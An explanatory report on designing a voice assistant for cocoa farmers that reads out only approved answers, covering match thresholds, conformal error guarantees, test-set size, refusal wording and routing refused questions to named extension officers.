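| 0.995 | 2,000 | 6 | 20% | 0.3% | 8,120 | 9,200 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |

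The lowest totals are at 0.95 and 0.995, as the formula predicts. The threshold is the minimum score a question needs to be answered, and most accepted questions score well above it. Selective risk is an average over all the accepted questions, so a threshold of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of the answers are wrong.

When a wrong answer is as bad as 200 refusals, the best threshold lowers the total by only 8% compared with sending every question to the officer, and a threshold of 0.95 nearly doubles the total. Automatic answers may therefore add too little to be worth offering on the most dangerous subjects.

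Coverage and selective risk mean little separately. A supplier can advertise a selective risk of 0.3% by answering only the easiest fifth of the questions, or a coverage of 100% by never refusing. Two systems can be compared by their risk at the same coverage, or by their weighted totals of wrong answers and refusals once somebody has agreed how much weight each should carry.

### Guarantees, and what breaks them

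Some methods promise in advance that wrong answers will stay below a chosen rate. Conformal methods do this with a sample of labelled questions. In one common version, conformal risk control, the operator runs n labelled questions through the system and picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

where δ is the maximum error rate. With 999 questions and a δ of 1%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers in the sample. The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen question. The method doesn't need calibrated scores, only labels.

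A conformal threshold needs later questions to be exchangeable with the sample used to set it, meaning that if someone shuffled the old and new questions together, you couldn't tell which were which. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested what happens when they aren't exchangeable. They took 45,000 prompts sorted by subject, set a conformal threshold on the first 10% and left it unchanged. The threshold kept errors below 1% on those first prompts. By the end, wrong answers had reached 11–13% of all the prompts, and about one in five reused answers was wrong.

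Sorting prompts by subject is an extreme test, but farmers' questions do change with the seasons. A service that sets its threshold during the harvest, when people ask about drying and prices, may get mostly disease questions once the rains come. The service can also break the guarantee through its own updates, because a new speech recogniser changes the transcripts and a new text on pale fibres changes which questions count as near-misses.

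vCache, which Schroeder and colleagues designed to keep learning as questions arrive, coped much better. Its guarantee covers each question separately, provided that its S-shaped curve describes the data correctly and the questions arrive independently from an unchanging mix. Cui and colleagues rebuilt it from the official code and tried it on five streams of queries with three error limits each. It stayed within the limit in 14 of the 15 combinations, including the sorted prompts at 1%, and exceeded it by 43% in the worst run.

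This caution limits how often vCache can reuse answers. It never reuses a stored answer until it has at least four labels for that answer, and on the three shuffled streams 33–64% of its decisions fell on answers with fewer. But when *Many Steps into One* removed the margin for uncertainty from its own version of vCache, the system reused answers for about 85% of queries and its accuracy fell below that of the live language model.

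Both limits count wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system didn't answer, so operators can easily misread them. On a stream of web searches, vCache with a limit of 1% reused answers for 3.5% of queries. The limit alone would have allowed more than a quarter of those reused answers to be wrong. In practice, vCache made only 12–55% of the errors its limit allowed on the shuffled streams, but even 12% would mean that about 3% of the reused web-search answers were wrong. An operator who expects the system to answer half the questions and wants at most 1% of those answers to be wrong needs a limit of 0.5%.

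Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, stayed within the error limit in all 15 combinations and reused 40% more answers than vCache on the shuffled streams. It shares evidence among paraphrases, so a new wording can draw on labels already collected for similar ones. It also keeps a running count of estimated errors and tightens the threshold when the count exceeds the allowance. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the benchmark's labels for web searches were more lenient than their human reviewers, so meeting the limit there may still allow more errors than a person would accept.

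Part of the method would suit a service with approved answers. For a random share of the questions it would have answered from storage, Surplus uses the language model instead and checks whether the stored answer would have been right. If it checks 10% and finds 3 wrong, it estimates that 27 wrong answers reached users (3 × 0.9/0.1). Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever order the questions arrive in, so a change of season doesn't bias it. A farm service could do the same by having someone who knows farming listen to a random tenth of the answered calls. The officer can also label refused questions by noting whether the closest approved text would have answered the farmer.

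Such checks detect a problem only after some callers have heard wrong answers. They are also imprecise when errors are rare, since by chance alone the count could have been one or six instead of those three.

### Building a test set

Before launch, a service needs a test set of recorded questions for which people have decided the right outcome. The set should include questions the library can answer, phrased in as many ways as farmers phrase them, to reveal false refusals. It should also include near-misses to reveal false acceptances. These are simplest to make by changing one detail of an answerable question, such as the product, quantity or date, or by adding or removing "not". Finally, the set needs questions the library doesn't cover at all, both unrelated ones, such as a request for a football score, and ones like Kwaku's that concern cocoa but match no text.

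| Question put to a library with a text on removing pods with black pod | Right outcome |
|---|---|
| "This black pod sickness, do I cut the pod off?" | Read out the text |
| "Should I spray a pod that has black pod disease?" | Refuse |
| "There are pale fibres near the beans. What should I do?" | Refuse |
| "Who won the match last night?" | Refuse |

People who have read the approved texts tend to repeat their wording, so the questions should come from farmers who haven't. Farmers will speak more naturally if they are given a photograph or a diseased pod and asked what they would want to know than if they are given a sentence to read. They should record on their own phones, outdoors, with whatever wind, motorbikes and radios are around. Adding artificial noise to studio recordings is cheaper, but it doesn't reproduce how people hesitate, restart or mix English brand names into Twi.

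Two people should listen to each recording and judge it separately. If they read only the transcript, they would approve the fungicide dose in the earlier example, because the recogniser dropped the brand name. Disagreements between them often show that an approved text is ambiguous.

The service should report results separately for each language and accent. A combined result can look good because most of the recordings come from the group whose speech the recogniser transcribes most accurately.

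Finally, the designer can't show that the threshold works by testing it on the same questions used to choose it, because the value was picked to suit them. Cui and colleagues set aside 20% of each shuffled stream for choosing settings and tested on the other 80%. A farm service should keep all of one farmer's recordings, and all the variations on one question, on the same side of that split. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of questions the designer tuned for.

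### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the system answers 300 test questions and every answer fits. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time will sometimes get through 300 questions without a mistake. The chance of that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The test therefore rules out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. To rule out 0.1%, the system has to answer about 3,000 questions without an error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is also just under 0.05. The rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials comes from this calculation.

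A single error in 300 answers raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 475 answers in total, with no further errors. Singh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 100 borderline matches between questions and stored answers, and it agreed with human labels on 99. They took this as support for using a language model as a verifier. The result is encouraging, but by the same calculation the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 4.7%.

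These numbers include only answered questions. If the system refuses half the questions, getting 300 answers takes 600 recordings. The numbers also apply to each group of speakers separately. If 270 error-free answers came from speakers of one dialect and 30 from speakers of another, the error rate for the second group could still be nearly 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the recogniser either works for a given voice or doesn't, 300 recordings from 30 farmers may be worth little more than 30 questions as evidence. If each of the 20 to 50 farmers in AgriVoice's planned pilot asked ten questions and the system answered half, the pilot would yield 100 to 250 answers. Even with no errors and complete independence, the upper limit on the error rate would be between 1.2% and 3%. That might be enough for advice on drying beans, but it is far from enough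 to support a threshold of 0.995 for chemical doses, because just ruling out an error rate of 0.5% at the same confidence level would take 600 error-free answers.

### Why a hard test doesn't give the live error rate

A test full of near-misses is useful for finding faults and for checking that a new version hasn't reintroduced old ones. Its error rate is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary calls, because the rate depends on the mix of questions. For example, a system that gives a wrong answer to 1% of the questions its library covers, 20% of near-misses and 1% of unrelated questions would have a much higher error rate on this test than on calls with few near-misses.

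| | Covered | Near-misses | Unrelated | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.3 |
| Service with a broad library | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Service with a narrow library | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10.5 |

The same system looks worse in the test than in the first service and better than in the second. A designer who knows the mix of questions in live calls can reweight the results, but that works only if the invented near-misses are about as hard as the ones farmers ask. They could be harder, because their author was trying to fool the system, or easier, because no author can anticipate every question. For the same reason, the limits of 1% and 0.1% apply to live calls only if the test questions are a random sample of live calls.

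A service can collect such a sample before launch by running the assistant silently. The officer answers every farmer's question, so no farmer hears an untested answer, while the software records whether it would have refused and, if not, which text it would have read out. Reviewers then listen to the recordings and count the mistakes. Because the officer has to answer everything, the silent run probably has to be short. It also doesn't show how callers respond to the assistant, for example by leaving out the pale fibres when they ask again after a refusal, so the random checks have to continue after launch.

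## What should the assistant say when it refuses?

When a question falls below the threshold, the assistant can ask the caller to repeat it, ask for one missing fact, or refuse and pass the question to an officer. The right choice depends on why the question fell below the threshold.

### Repeat, clarify or refuse

Asking Kwaku to repeat himself makes sense if a passing motorbike drowned out half of his voice note. If the recording is clear and the library has nothing on pale fibres, a second recording will fail like the first. Asking for one would also suggest that he could get an answer by explaining himself better.

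The system can usually tell these cases apart because its log records which check each question failed. The earlier pseudocode treats every failure as a refusal, but a service could allow one more attempt in the first three cases below.

| What the checks found | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Low speech confidence, or a long recording with a short transcript | Ask for a new recording and give the reason, such as wind |
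| Two likely transcripts that lead to different texts | Ask which one the caller meant, for example "spray" or "don't spray" |
| A text that fits only if a missing fact is right, such as the product's name | Ask for that fact |
| A clear transcript and no fitting text | Refuse and escalate |
| A fitting text that has expired or is locked | Refuse and escalate |
| A verifier that failed or timed out | Refuse and escalate |

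*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes similar rules for AI agents that edit records or make payments. If someone tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, because a general request for "more information" doesn't tell the user what to supply. When the agent can't confirm something, it should run one limited check, then hand over to a person if it is still unsure. The paper's tests measured whether software blocked risky actions, so they don't show how callers would react to such questions.

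The assistant should ask a narrowing question only if some reply to it would lead to an approved text, so it should leave "What colour are the fibres?" to the officer. It also shouldn't offer the titles of the closest texts. If it asks "Is this about black pod or about spraying?", both options are wrong, and Kwaku may pick one because he assumes the assistant knows better.

### Ten replies to a failed turn

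Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, compared ten ways for RoomLine, their room-booking system, to respond when it could not interpret what a caller said. For one group of participants, RoomLine picked a reply at random each time. They counted a recovery if RoomLine correctly interpreted the caller's next turn.

| What RoomLine did | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
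| Summarised the booking so far and listed what the caller could say | 58.5% |
| Briefly listed what the caller could say | 56.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Explained its question and listed what the caller could say | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question in more detail | 37.7% |
| Said only that it might not have understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
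| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

RoomLine used each reply only 46 to 90 times, so small differences between replies mean little. There was too little data to rank the top three replies among themselves, or the bottom four.

"Can you please repeat that?" worked poorly when the software chose replies at random. In the second group, a person listened to the calls and had a second or two to choose each reply. Recovery after a request to repeat was higher in this group, at 53.0%, probably because the person could hear whether noise had caused the problem.

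Better choices helped most where recognition was worst. The share of successful bookings rose from 31.6% to 57.4% among non-native English speakers and stayed at 85.2% among native speakers. The study had only 12 non-native speakers, and software can't hear a call as a person does. Still, a service for Twi speakers has good reason to match its reply to the cause of the failure.

### How many times to ask

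Bohus and Rudnicky describe a common routine in which a system apologises and repeats its question after the first failure, offers more help after the second and transfers the caller to a person after the third. A service that gives only approved answers should probably stop sooner. It could reasonably ask the caller to repeat the question once, ask one narrowing question, and then refuse if it still has no match.

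Each further retry recovers fewer questions. RoomLine recovered from 39.3% of its failures with non-native speakers. If that rate held for every retry, the first would recover 39 of every 100 failed questions, the second 24 and the third 14. The actual decline is likely to be steeper, because one error made another more likely on the next turn. Callers get frustrated, and whatever caused the first recognition error is often still present.

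Retries also give the assistant more chances to accept a near-miss. If each attempt at a question outside the library has a 5% chance of a false acceptance, three independent attempts have about a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³). Later attempts may be riskier than the first, since people in the 2018 medical experiment left out crucial details when they tried again.

The system should therefore keep the first recording and give the verifier both versions of the question. If Kwaku first mentions pale fibres and then asks only about a "bad pod", the assistant should still read out a text only if it covers the fibres.

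### Why a related reply is tempting

RoomLine's most successful reply was to stop asking whether the caller wanted a small or a large room and suggest a particular room. This was harmless because the caller could turn the suggestion down. The equivalent on a farm line would be to read out the black pod text and see whether Kwaku objects.

A 2020 study by Cho and Rader might seem to support offering related information when the assistant has no answer. Participants looked up information with a Google Home smart speaker. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) summarise the results in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*. In 40% of its responses, the speaker said it couldn't help. Another 23% were related to the question, 24% were unhelpful, and in the remaining 13% the speaker had misheard. People asked a follow-up question more often after a related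 response than after "Sorry, I'm not sure how to help", which gave them no clue about what had gone wrong.

A follow-up question shows that the caller kept talking, not that they got the right answer. If a designer judges replies by how long callers stay on the line, near-misses will look better than refusals. RoomLine's recovery rate has a similar limitation, because it measures only whether the system understood the next turn. Bohus later built a method that let a working telephone system learn which replies led to recovery most often. If a farm service used the same measure, its software could learn to offer near-misses.

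A refusal can give the caller the useful part of a related response without giving any advice. "I don't have a checked answer about pale fibres inside a pod" shows Kwaku that the assistant caught the main detail and that the library has no checked answer about it. The assistant shouldn't add that it has a text on black pod, because Kwaku might take that as a diagnosis.

### Does repeating the question make an answer safer?

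Repeating a caller's question before answering may help the caller notice a mistake. Bickmore and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 32 adults, all native English speakers. Each person read four medication questions aloud to four simulated assistants, which a researcher operated behind the scenes. The questions and answers came from the team's 2018 experiment, and clinicians had judged every answer harmful for the person described.

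Before answering, each assistant repeated the question either correctly or in a garbled form based on Siri's real mistakes. One participant asked about taking ginseng with Coumadin and heard back a question about "Cumberland" and "traditional Chinese Jensen". After the answer, half the assistants added a disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. Every participant heard all four combinations of paraphrase and disclaimer, then said what they would do.

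| | Would follow the advice | Would look for more information |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct paraphrase | 33 of 64 | 17 of 64 |
| After a garbled paraphrase | 21 of 64 | 26 of 64 |

The disclaimer made participants more likely to say they would contact a health professional (19 of 64 cases with it, 4 of 64 without it). The paper doesn't report whether the disclaimer reduced the number who followed the harmful advice.

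The evidence on paraphrases is weaker than it first appears and is best treated as suggestive. For the effect on following the advice, Bickmore and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 3.1 with one degree of freedom and a P value of .04. The usual two-sided P value for that statistic is .078, above the conventional limit of .05. Half of that is .039, so the published value looks like the result of a one-sided test, although the paper doesn't say so. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. But they also report P = .04 for the effect on looking for more information, with a statistic of 13.26, which would normally give a P value of about .0003. At least one of those two reported numbers must be wrong. The disclaimer result is much clearer, since the counts differ by a factor of nearly five.

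If the effect is real, a correct paraphrase made people more willing to follow advice that could hurt them. One participant said they trusted the assistant because it had listened. Another thought the assistant had understood the whole question and could therefore say the medicine was safe.

A correct paraphrase shows only that the recogniser got the words right, but participants took it as a sign that the answer was right too. If the assistant says "You asked about pale fibres near the beans" and then reads out the black pod text, Kwaku is more likely to believe that text, though it fits his question no better than before. A garbled paraphrase gives some warning, but participants who heard one still chose to follow the harmful advice about a third of the time.

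Some people found the disclaimer responsible, while others saw it as legal cover or said that the extra words made the answer harder to follow. Several said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. The researchers recommend that the assistant always repeat the question but give a warning only when someone asks for medical advice. They also argue that systems built mainly to give medical advice shouldn't accept free-form questions. A library of approved answers only partly meets that objection, since a caller can still hear the wrong answer.

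The study measured what people said they would do after using each assistant for the first time, and participants read from a script. Most were also well educated. A disclaimer that sends people to a professional works only if they can reach one, and a farmer told to "ask an expert" may not know any. If the assistant passes his question to an officer when it refuses, he doesn't have to find an expert himself.

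### A refusal for Kwaku

When the assistant refuses, it gives no advice, so a correct paraphrase of Kwaku's question can't make bad advice more credible. Kwaku can instead tell from the paraphrase that the right question has gone to the officer. The left column below shows a complete message, translated from Twi, with an invented name for the officer.

| Words | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "You asked about pale fibres near the beans in a cocoa pod. You want to know whether to remove the pod, spray the tree or leave it alone." | Kwaku can check what the assistant understood, and hears that the fibres matter. |
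| "I don't have a checked answer to that." | This puts the gap in the library. "Checked" is plainer than "approved". |
| "This doesn't mean that the pod is healthy or that spraying is safe." | Some people take the lack of an answer to mean there is no danger. |
| "I have sent your voice note to Abena Owusu, the extension officer for your area." | Kwaku knows who has his question and that he needn't explain it again. |
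| "She will send you a voice message by five o'clock tomorrow, Tuesday." | A day and time tell him how long to wait, and when to complain. |
| "While you wait, please send a photograph of the inside of the pod." | He can do something useful that doesn't commit him to any treatment. |
| "If I have your question wrong, tell me in another voice note." | He can correct a mistake without starting again. |

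The message is about 100 words long and would take about forty seconds to hear in English. Kwaku can replay it on WhatsApp, but a phone service might leave out the second and last sentences.

The instruction on what to do while waiting needs the most care, because even a cautious suggestion can be farming advice. For example, telling a farmer to "keep the pod somewhere safe" could be a mistake if the disease spreads from cut pods. An agronomist should approve anything the assistant tells farmers to do, including in a refusal. A possible emergency needs entirely different wording.

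The sentence about Abena Owusu has to be true when Kwaku hears it, so the assistant should wait until the system confirms that her case record exists before saying it, and then give a deadline she can meet. If the system can't create the record, the assistant should tell Kwaku that it couldn't pass his question on and give him a number to call.

Most of the message can be a fixed recording that the agronomist and the translator have reviewed. The summary of the question is harder, because the system has to build it from an unreliable transcript. If speech-recognition confidence is low, "your question about a cocoa pod" is better than a detailed summary that may be garbled. In the 2021 experiment, 25 of the 32 participants preferred to talk again to an assistant that had repeated their question correctly. The service can't rely on Kwaku to correct the summary, so the officer should listen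 to the original recording.

Here is a bad refusal of the same question:

> "Sorry, I didn't quite get that. It sounds as if your pod may have a disease such as black pod, and farmers often remove affected pods. I'm not an expert, so please consult a professional. Is there anything else I can help you with?"

In its apology, the assistant blames a hearing problem that didn't occur, so Kwaku may waste time recording the question again. It then gives him the near-miss anyway, in vaguer words than the reviewers approved. The disclaimer leaves him to find an expert himself, and the closing question implies that the assistant has dealt with his problem. A reviewer who checked the transcript only for an apology and a disclaimer might still count this reply as a refusal.

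### What refusals do to trust

The system should decide whether a match is good enough before it speaks, then either read out the text plainly or refuse plainly. A warning such as "This may not fit your case" would let it read out doubtful matches instead of refusing, but farmers who heard the warning might ignore some good advice and still be unable to spot the near-misses. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI system's answers, without making their decisions more accurate.

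There is less evidence on refusals themselves, especially spoken ones. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but frequent refusals as incompetence, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how often users encounter refusals. Frequency could matter a lot for a cautious farm service. If each question has a 50% chance of being refused, one farmer in eight will have their first three refused.

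The study also raises the possibility that refusing some questions makes a system's other answers seem more trustworthy. This would help farmers who receive an answer that fits their question, but it would also make any near-miss that got past the checks more convincing. A service that refuses often therefore needs to be just as careful about the answers it reads out.

A pilot needs to measure what farmers do as well as what they think of the service. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about how to act. Kwaku might give the assistant a high rating and still buy a spray before the officer replies. Another farmer might distrust the service but follow its advice because he has nobody else to ask.

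Telling farmers in advance what the library covers could make refusals less surprising. In a thesis on Google Home, Cho (2018) found that some people expected it to work like Google search. A farmer who expects the same may think the assistant is broken when it can't answer a question about cocoa. A help command probably won't correct this expectation. Bohus and Rudnicky told RoomLine's users they could say "help" at any time, but users did so in only 7 of 226 conversations. The farm service could instead list its subjects in a welcome message and mention that an officer answers everything else.

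The wording of a refusal can't make up for an officer who doesn't reply. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also cites evidence that people's acceptance of AI advice depends more on the accuracy they have seen than on the confidence the system expresses. People may well judge promises to call back the same way, by whether earlier ones were kept. If Kwaku has no message from Abena Owusu by five o'clock on Tuesday, he has little reason to wait for a reply the next time the assistant refuses.

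## Who should receive the question, and how does it reach them?

Whether Kwaku gets his voice message by five o'clock on Tuesday depends on who receives his question on Monday. The service could put it in a shared inbox that every extension officer can open, or send it to one officer by name. Research on requests for help supports sending it to a named officer, though the best-known experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

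### One recipient or several?

When a question goes to five people, each may leave it to the other four, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam tested for this by e-mailing 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, as a fictitious student asking whether it had a biology faculty. They addressed some people alone and others together with four more, The Tribune (2002) reported. According to a blog post, *spamming wont get answer* (2007), 64% of the people addressed alone replied, compared with half of those addressed in a group. People addressed alone were also twice as likely to send a very helpful reply.

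In *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) e-mailed 400 graduate students to ask for the address of their university library's website. Each e-mail appeared to have gone to 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. The reply rate was 36% when there appeared to be one or two recipients and 14% when there appeared to be 15 or 50. There was no detectable difference between one and two recipients, or between 15 and 50.

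Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, had students send Facebook messages asking one, three, six or nine friends to fill in a survey, and found no clear effect of group size among the 471 recipients. Using names had a clearer effect, with 23% of people greeted by name completing the survey, compared with 12% of the rest. Without names, the response rate was 19.2% for people messaged alone, 5.5% in groups of six and 7.9% in groups of nine. With names, it barely depended on group size. This suggests that naming people can offset the effect of a crowd, but the pattern could be chance, because a formal test found no interaction between naming and group size.

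All these figures give each recipient's chance of replying, but Kwaku needs only one reply. If five people each have a 50% chance of replying, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), compared with 64% for a person addressed alone. On these numbers, the shared inbox is more likely to get a reply, although two or three people would typically answer and might contradict each other. The recipients also had no obligation to the sender, unlike an officer whose job is to reply.

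There is a theoretical reason to expect worse from a group. In an interview with Swearingen (2004), Barron mentioned the volunteer's dilemma, an economic model in which everyone benefits if somebody does a task but each person would rather somebody else did it. Suppose each of n officers values a farmer getting an answer at b, and answering costs her c, which is less than b. An officer who answers ends up with b − c. One who stays silent gets b for free unless the others stay silent too. The officers are in equilibrium when these two choices are equally good, which happens when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. The chance that nobody answers is then

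(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If the effort of answering is a fifth of what the answer is worth, the chance of no answer is 4% with two officers and 13% with five, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. A single officer always answers, because she knows nobody else will.

The e-mail experiments can't show whether real teams behave like this. For that, somebody has to count the requests that nobody dealt with.

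### When two clinicians got the same alert

Singh, Thomas and colleagues, in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, studied imaging alerts at a veterans' medical centre in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Between November 2007 and June 2008, radiologists there flagged 1,196 scans and X-rays as needing action, and software alerted the clinician who had ordered each one. If that clinician wasn't the patient's regular doctor, the regular doctor usually got an alert too.

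When an alert went to two clinicians instead of one, the odds that nobody opened it within two weeks were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36). The odds that nobody followed it up within four weeks were also about twice as high (1.99, interval 1.06 to 3.48). This was so even though the researchers counted an alert as opened or followed up if either clinician had done it. If each clinician had independently missed 8% of alerts, they would both have missed the same alert less than 1% of the time.

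Overall, 92 alerts had no timely follow-up. Of these, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of the diagnoses were cancer. When the researchers phoned clinicians about missing follow-ups, seven volunteered that somebody else was responsible.

In Singh and colleagues' study, second alerts went out when a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in had ordered the test, rather than at random. Patients who move between clinicians may be easier to lose track of anyway. The analysis adjusted for some differences between clinicians but couldn't remove that problem, and the lower end of the second interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference. The study is still better evidence for a farm service than the e-mail experiments, because the recipients had a professional duty to act and the researchers measured whether anyone did.

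It also helps explain why Blair and colleagues saw no harm from a second recipient. When two students receive the same request, neither has any particular reason to think the other will handle it, whereas a specialist and a family doctor each have good reason to think so.

### A rota with one name at a time

The obvious objection to relying on one person is that they sleep, fall ill and eventually leave. If Kwaku's question is waiting for Abena Owusu while she is in hospital, he would have been better off with the shared inbox.

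A rota solves most of this. The system stores a role, such as "duty officer for Ashanti", and when it creates a case, it looks up who holds that role and who their deputy is. The deputy can see the case from the start but has no duty to answer it. If the first officer doesn't respond in time, the deputy becomes the owner. Barron gave Swearingen similar advice for help desks, where he thought it must be clear who has to respond, however many copies of a request go out. He expected copying people in the "cc" field of an e-mail to cause less trouble than adding them to the "To" field, since nobody expects people in "cc" to reply, but he hadn't tested this.

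A manager should keep the rota, and questions should pass to the deputy without the absent person having to do anything. At the Houston centre, doctors who were away could nominate a colleague to receive their alerts. That works for planned leave but not for sudden illness. When an officer leaves the job, the manager also has to reassign her open cases, because changing the rota affects only new ones.

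A service can always have one named person responsible for incoming questions without having somebody awake at all hours. A farm service can give a question that arrives at ten at night to the next morning's officer and promise a reply time that allows for this. A service that takes urgent health questions needs continuous cover. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness.

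### How many officers?

The number of officers depends on coverage. Suppose callers ask 400 questions a day and the assistant answers 80% of them. The other 80 go to an officer, and at six minutes each they take

80 × 6 = 480 minutes

or eight hours. That would fill one officer's whole working day, with no time for lunch, meetings or visits to farms.

At 70% coverage, the assistant still answers most questions, but it escalates 120 a day, which is twelve hours' work. This drop of ten percentage points raises the workload by half. With one officer, the backlog would grow by 40 questions a day and reach 200 questions, or 20 hours' work, after five days.

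Waits become long well before the workload exceeds the working day. A standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait before an officer starts on a question:

average wait = handling time × load / (1 − load)

Load is the share of the officer's working time that the questions take. The results below assume 400 questions a day, six minutes per question and one officer working eight hours.

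| Coverage | Escalations a day | Load | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 85% | 60 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 82% | 72 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 81% | 76 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 80% | 80 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 70% | 120 | 150% | Grows without limit |

If coverage falls from 82% to 81%, the officer gets four more questions a day and the wait for an answer doubles. Questions arrive in bunches, and she can clear a backlog only when she has spare minutes. At 95% load she has 24 of these a day, so one busy hour can leave her behind until the evening.

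The formula assumes that questions arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that some take much longer than others. If every question took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long. Voice notes that arrive overnight lengthen the morning waits, since 20 of them take two hours to answer, not counting new questions. The officer may also need more than six minutes per question, because the assistant has already answered the easy ones. At eight minutes each, 80 escalations take 10 hours and 40 minutes.

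The choice of threshold therefore also affects how many staff the service needs. In the earlier invented results, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cut coverage from 70% to 50%. For this service, that would add 80 escalations a day, enough to occupy another officer full-time. AgriVoice's planned pilot is much smaller. If each farmer asks ten questions and half are refused, as assumed earlier, the officer would get 10 to 25 questions a day over ten working days, or one to two and a half hours of work a day.

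Sharing a queue also shortens waits. Suppose two officers split 120 questions a day. If each has her own queue, the average wait is 18 minutes. If both take questions from a single queue as they become free, the average is about 8 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. A shared queue can still have a named owner. Abena Owusu, as duty officer, owns every question in the queue, and Kwaku hears her name. When a colleague accepts a question, ownership passes to that colleague, and the service tells the farmer.

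### Finding the right officer

Before choosing a person, the system should rule out anyone who is off duty, doesn't speak the caller's language or lacks the authority to answer. Sending the question to an officer who reads only a machine translation is risky, because the software may translate "cocoa" as "chicken". Authority can depend on the topic. For example, the agronomist might reserve questions about chemical doses for herself and two trained officers. If nobody is left, the question still goes to the duty officer, who doesn't need to know the answer but must find someone who does.

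Routing by topic is harder, because the system escalated the question after failing to match it. If it sends Kwaku's voice note to the black pod specialist because the black pod text scored highest, it relies on the same near-miss it refused to use as an answer. Routing by broad categories, such as diseases, chemicals and prices, is safer. The first officer can then pass the case on, but she should stay responsible for it until the second officer accepts it. Otherwise the question can go unanswered because each officer believes the other has it.

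Misrouted questions take up staff time. If one in five of 76 daily escalations first reaches the wrong officer, and she spends two minutes reading it and passing it on, that adds up to about half an hour a day. This is more than the 24 minutes that the officer at 95% load had to spare.

Researchers have measured how well AI agents stop more than how well they pass cases on. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested their rules for pausing on 144 scenarios with seven model families. Their software blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and scored 75–92% for usability on authorised tasks. Neither figure measures whether the right person received a case or could act on the information in it. A service can check this by having officers mark each case as theirs or not, and by comparing a sample of case records with the call recordings. It should also count the callers who asked for a person and never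 reached one.

On a phone line, the assistant could transfer the caller to the officer immediately. She could ask about the fibres herself, and Kwaku wouldn't have to wait for a call. But if there is one officer and she is busy 75% of the time, only about one caller in four would find her free. A service that promises live transfers therefore has to pay staff to be idle for part of the day. Replying later suits voice notes better and gives the officer time to look at a photograph or consult a colleague.

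If the service does offer transfers, the assistant should create the case record first and stay on the line until the officer answers. If she doesn't answer, the record becomes an ordinary escalation and Kwaku gets a reply time.

### The case record

The officer needs enough information to answer Kwaku without asking him to repeat himself. His record might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Kwaku's case |
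|---|---|
| Original recording | Voice note in Asante Twi, 48 seconds |
| Transcript and alternatives | All versions mention pale fibres near the beans |
| Earlier attempts and clarifying questions | None |
| Rejected candidates | Black pod text (0.86): nothing about pale fibres. Chemical treatment text (0.84): covers one product, and he named none |
| Reason for refusal | Clear transcript, no fitting text |
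| What the assistant told him | The full refusal, including the request for a photograph |
| Later messages | Photograph, received Monday at 14:20 |
| Reply route and consent | WhatsApp voice note; he agreed that an officer may hear the recording |
| Owner and deputy | Abena Owusu; Yaw Boateng |
| Times | Created Monday 14:00; accept by 16:00; reply by Tuesday 17:00 |

The recording should come first, because a Twi speaker can hear a brand name that the recogniser dropped. The rejected candidates should be further down. They save the officer from searching the library and let the editors see what nearly matched, but if the officer reads "black pod, 0.86" first, she may start to hear black pod in the recording. The record should also identify the version of each text, since an editor may change one before anyone reviews the case.

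Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that whenever an agent pauses, it records which condition it couldn't meet, what it did next and how that turned out. The officer needs a reason this specific, because "low confidence" would be of little use to her. If the reason is "No text covers pale fibres", she has to work out an answer, but if it is "The text on this fungicide expired on Friday", she may only need to check whether the old advice still holds.

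The officer needs the assistant's exact words because they contain promises and requests. Without them, she can't keep to the "five o'clock tomorrow" that the assistant told Kwaku, and she may ask him for another photograph when the assistant has already requested one.

### Acknowledgement and reassignment

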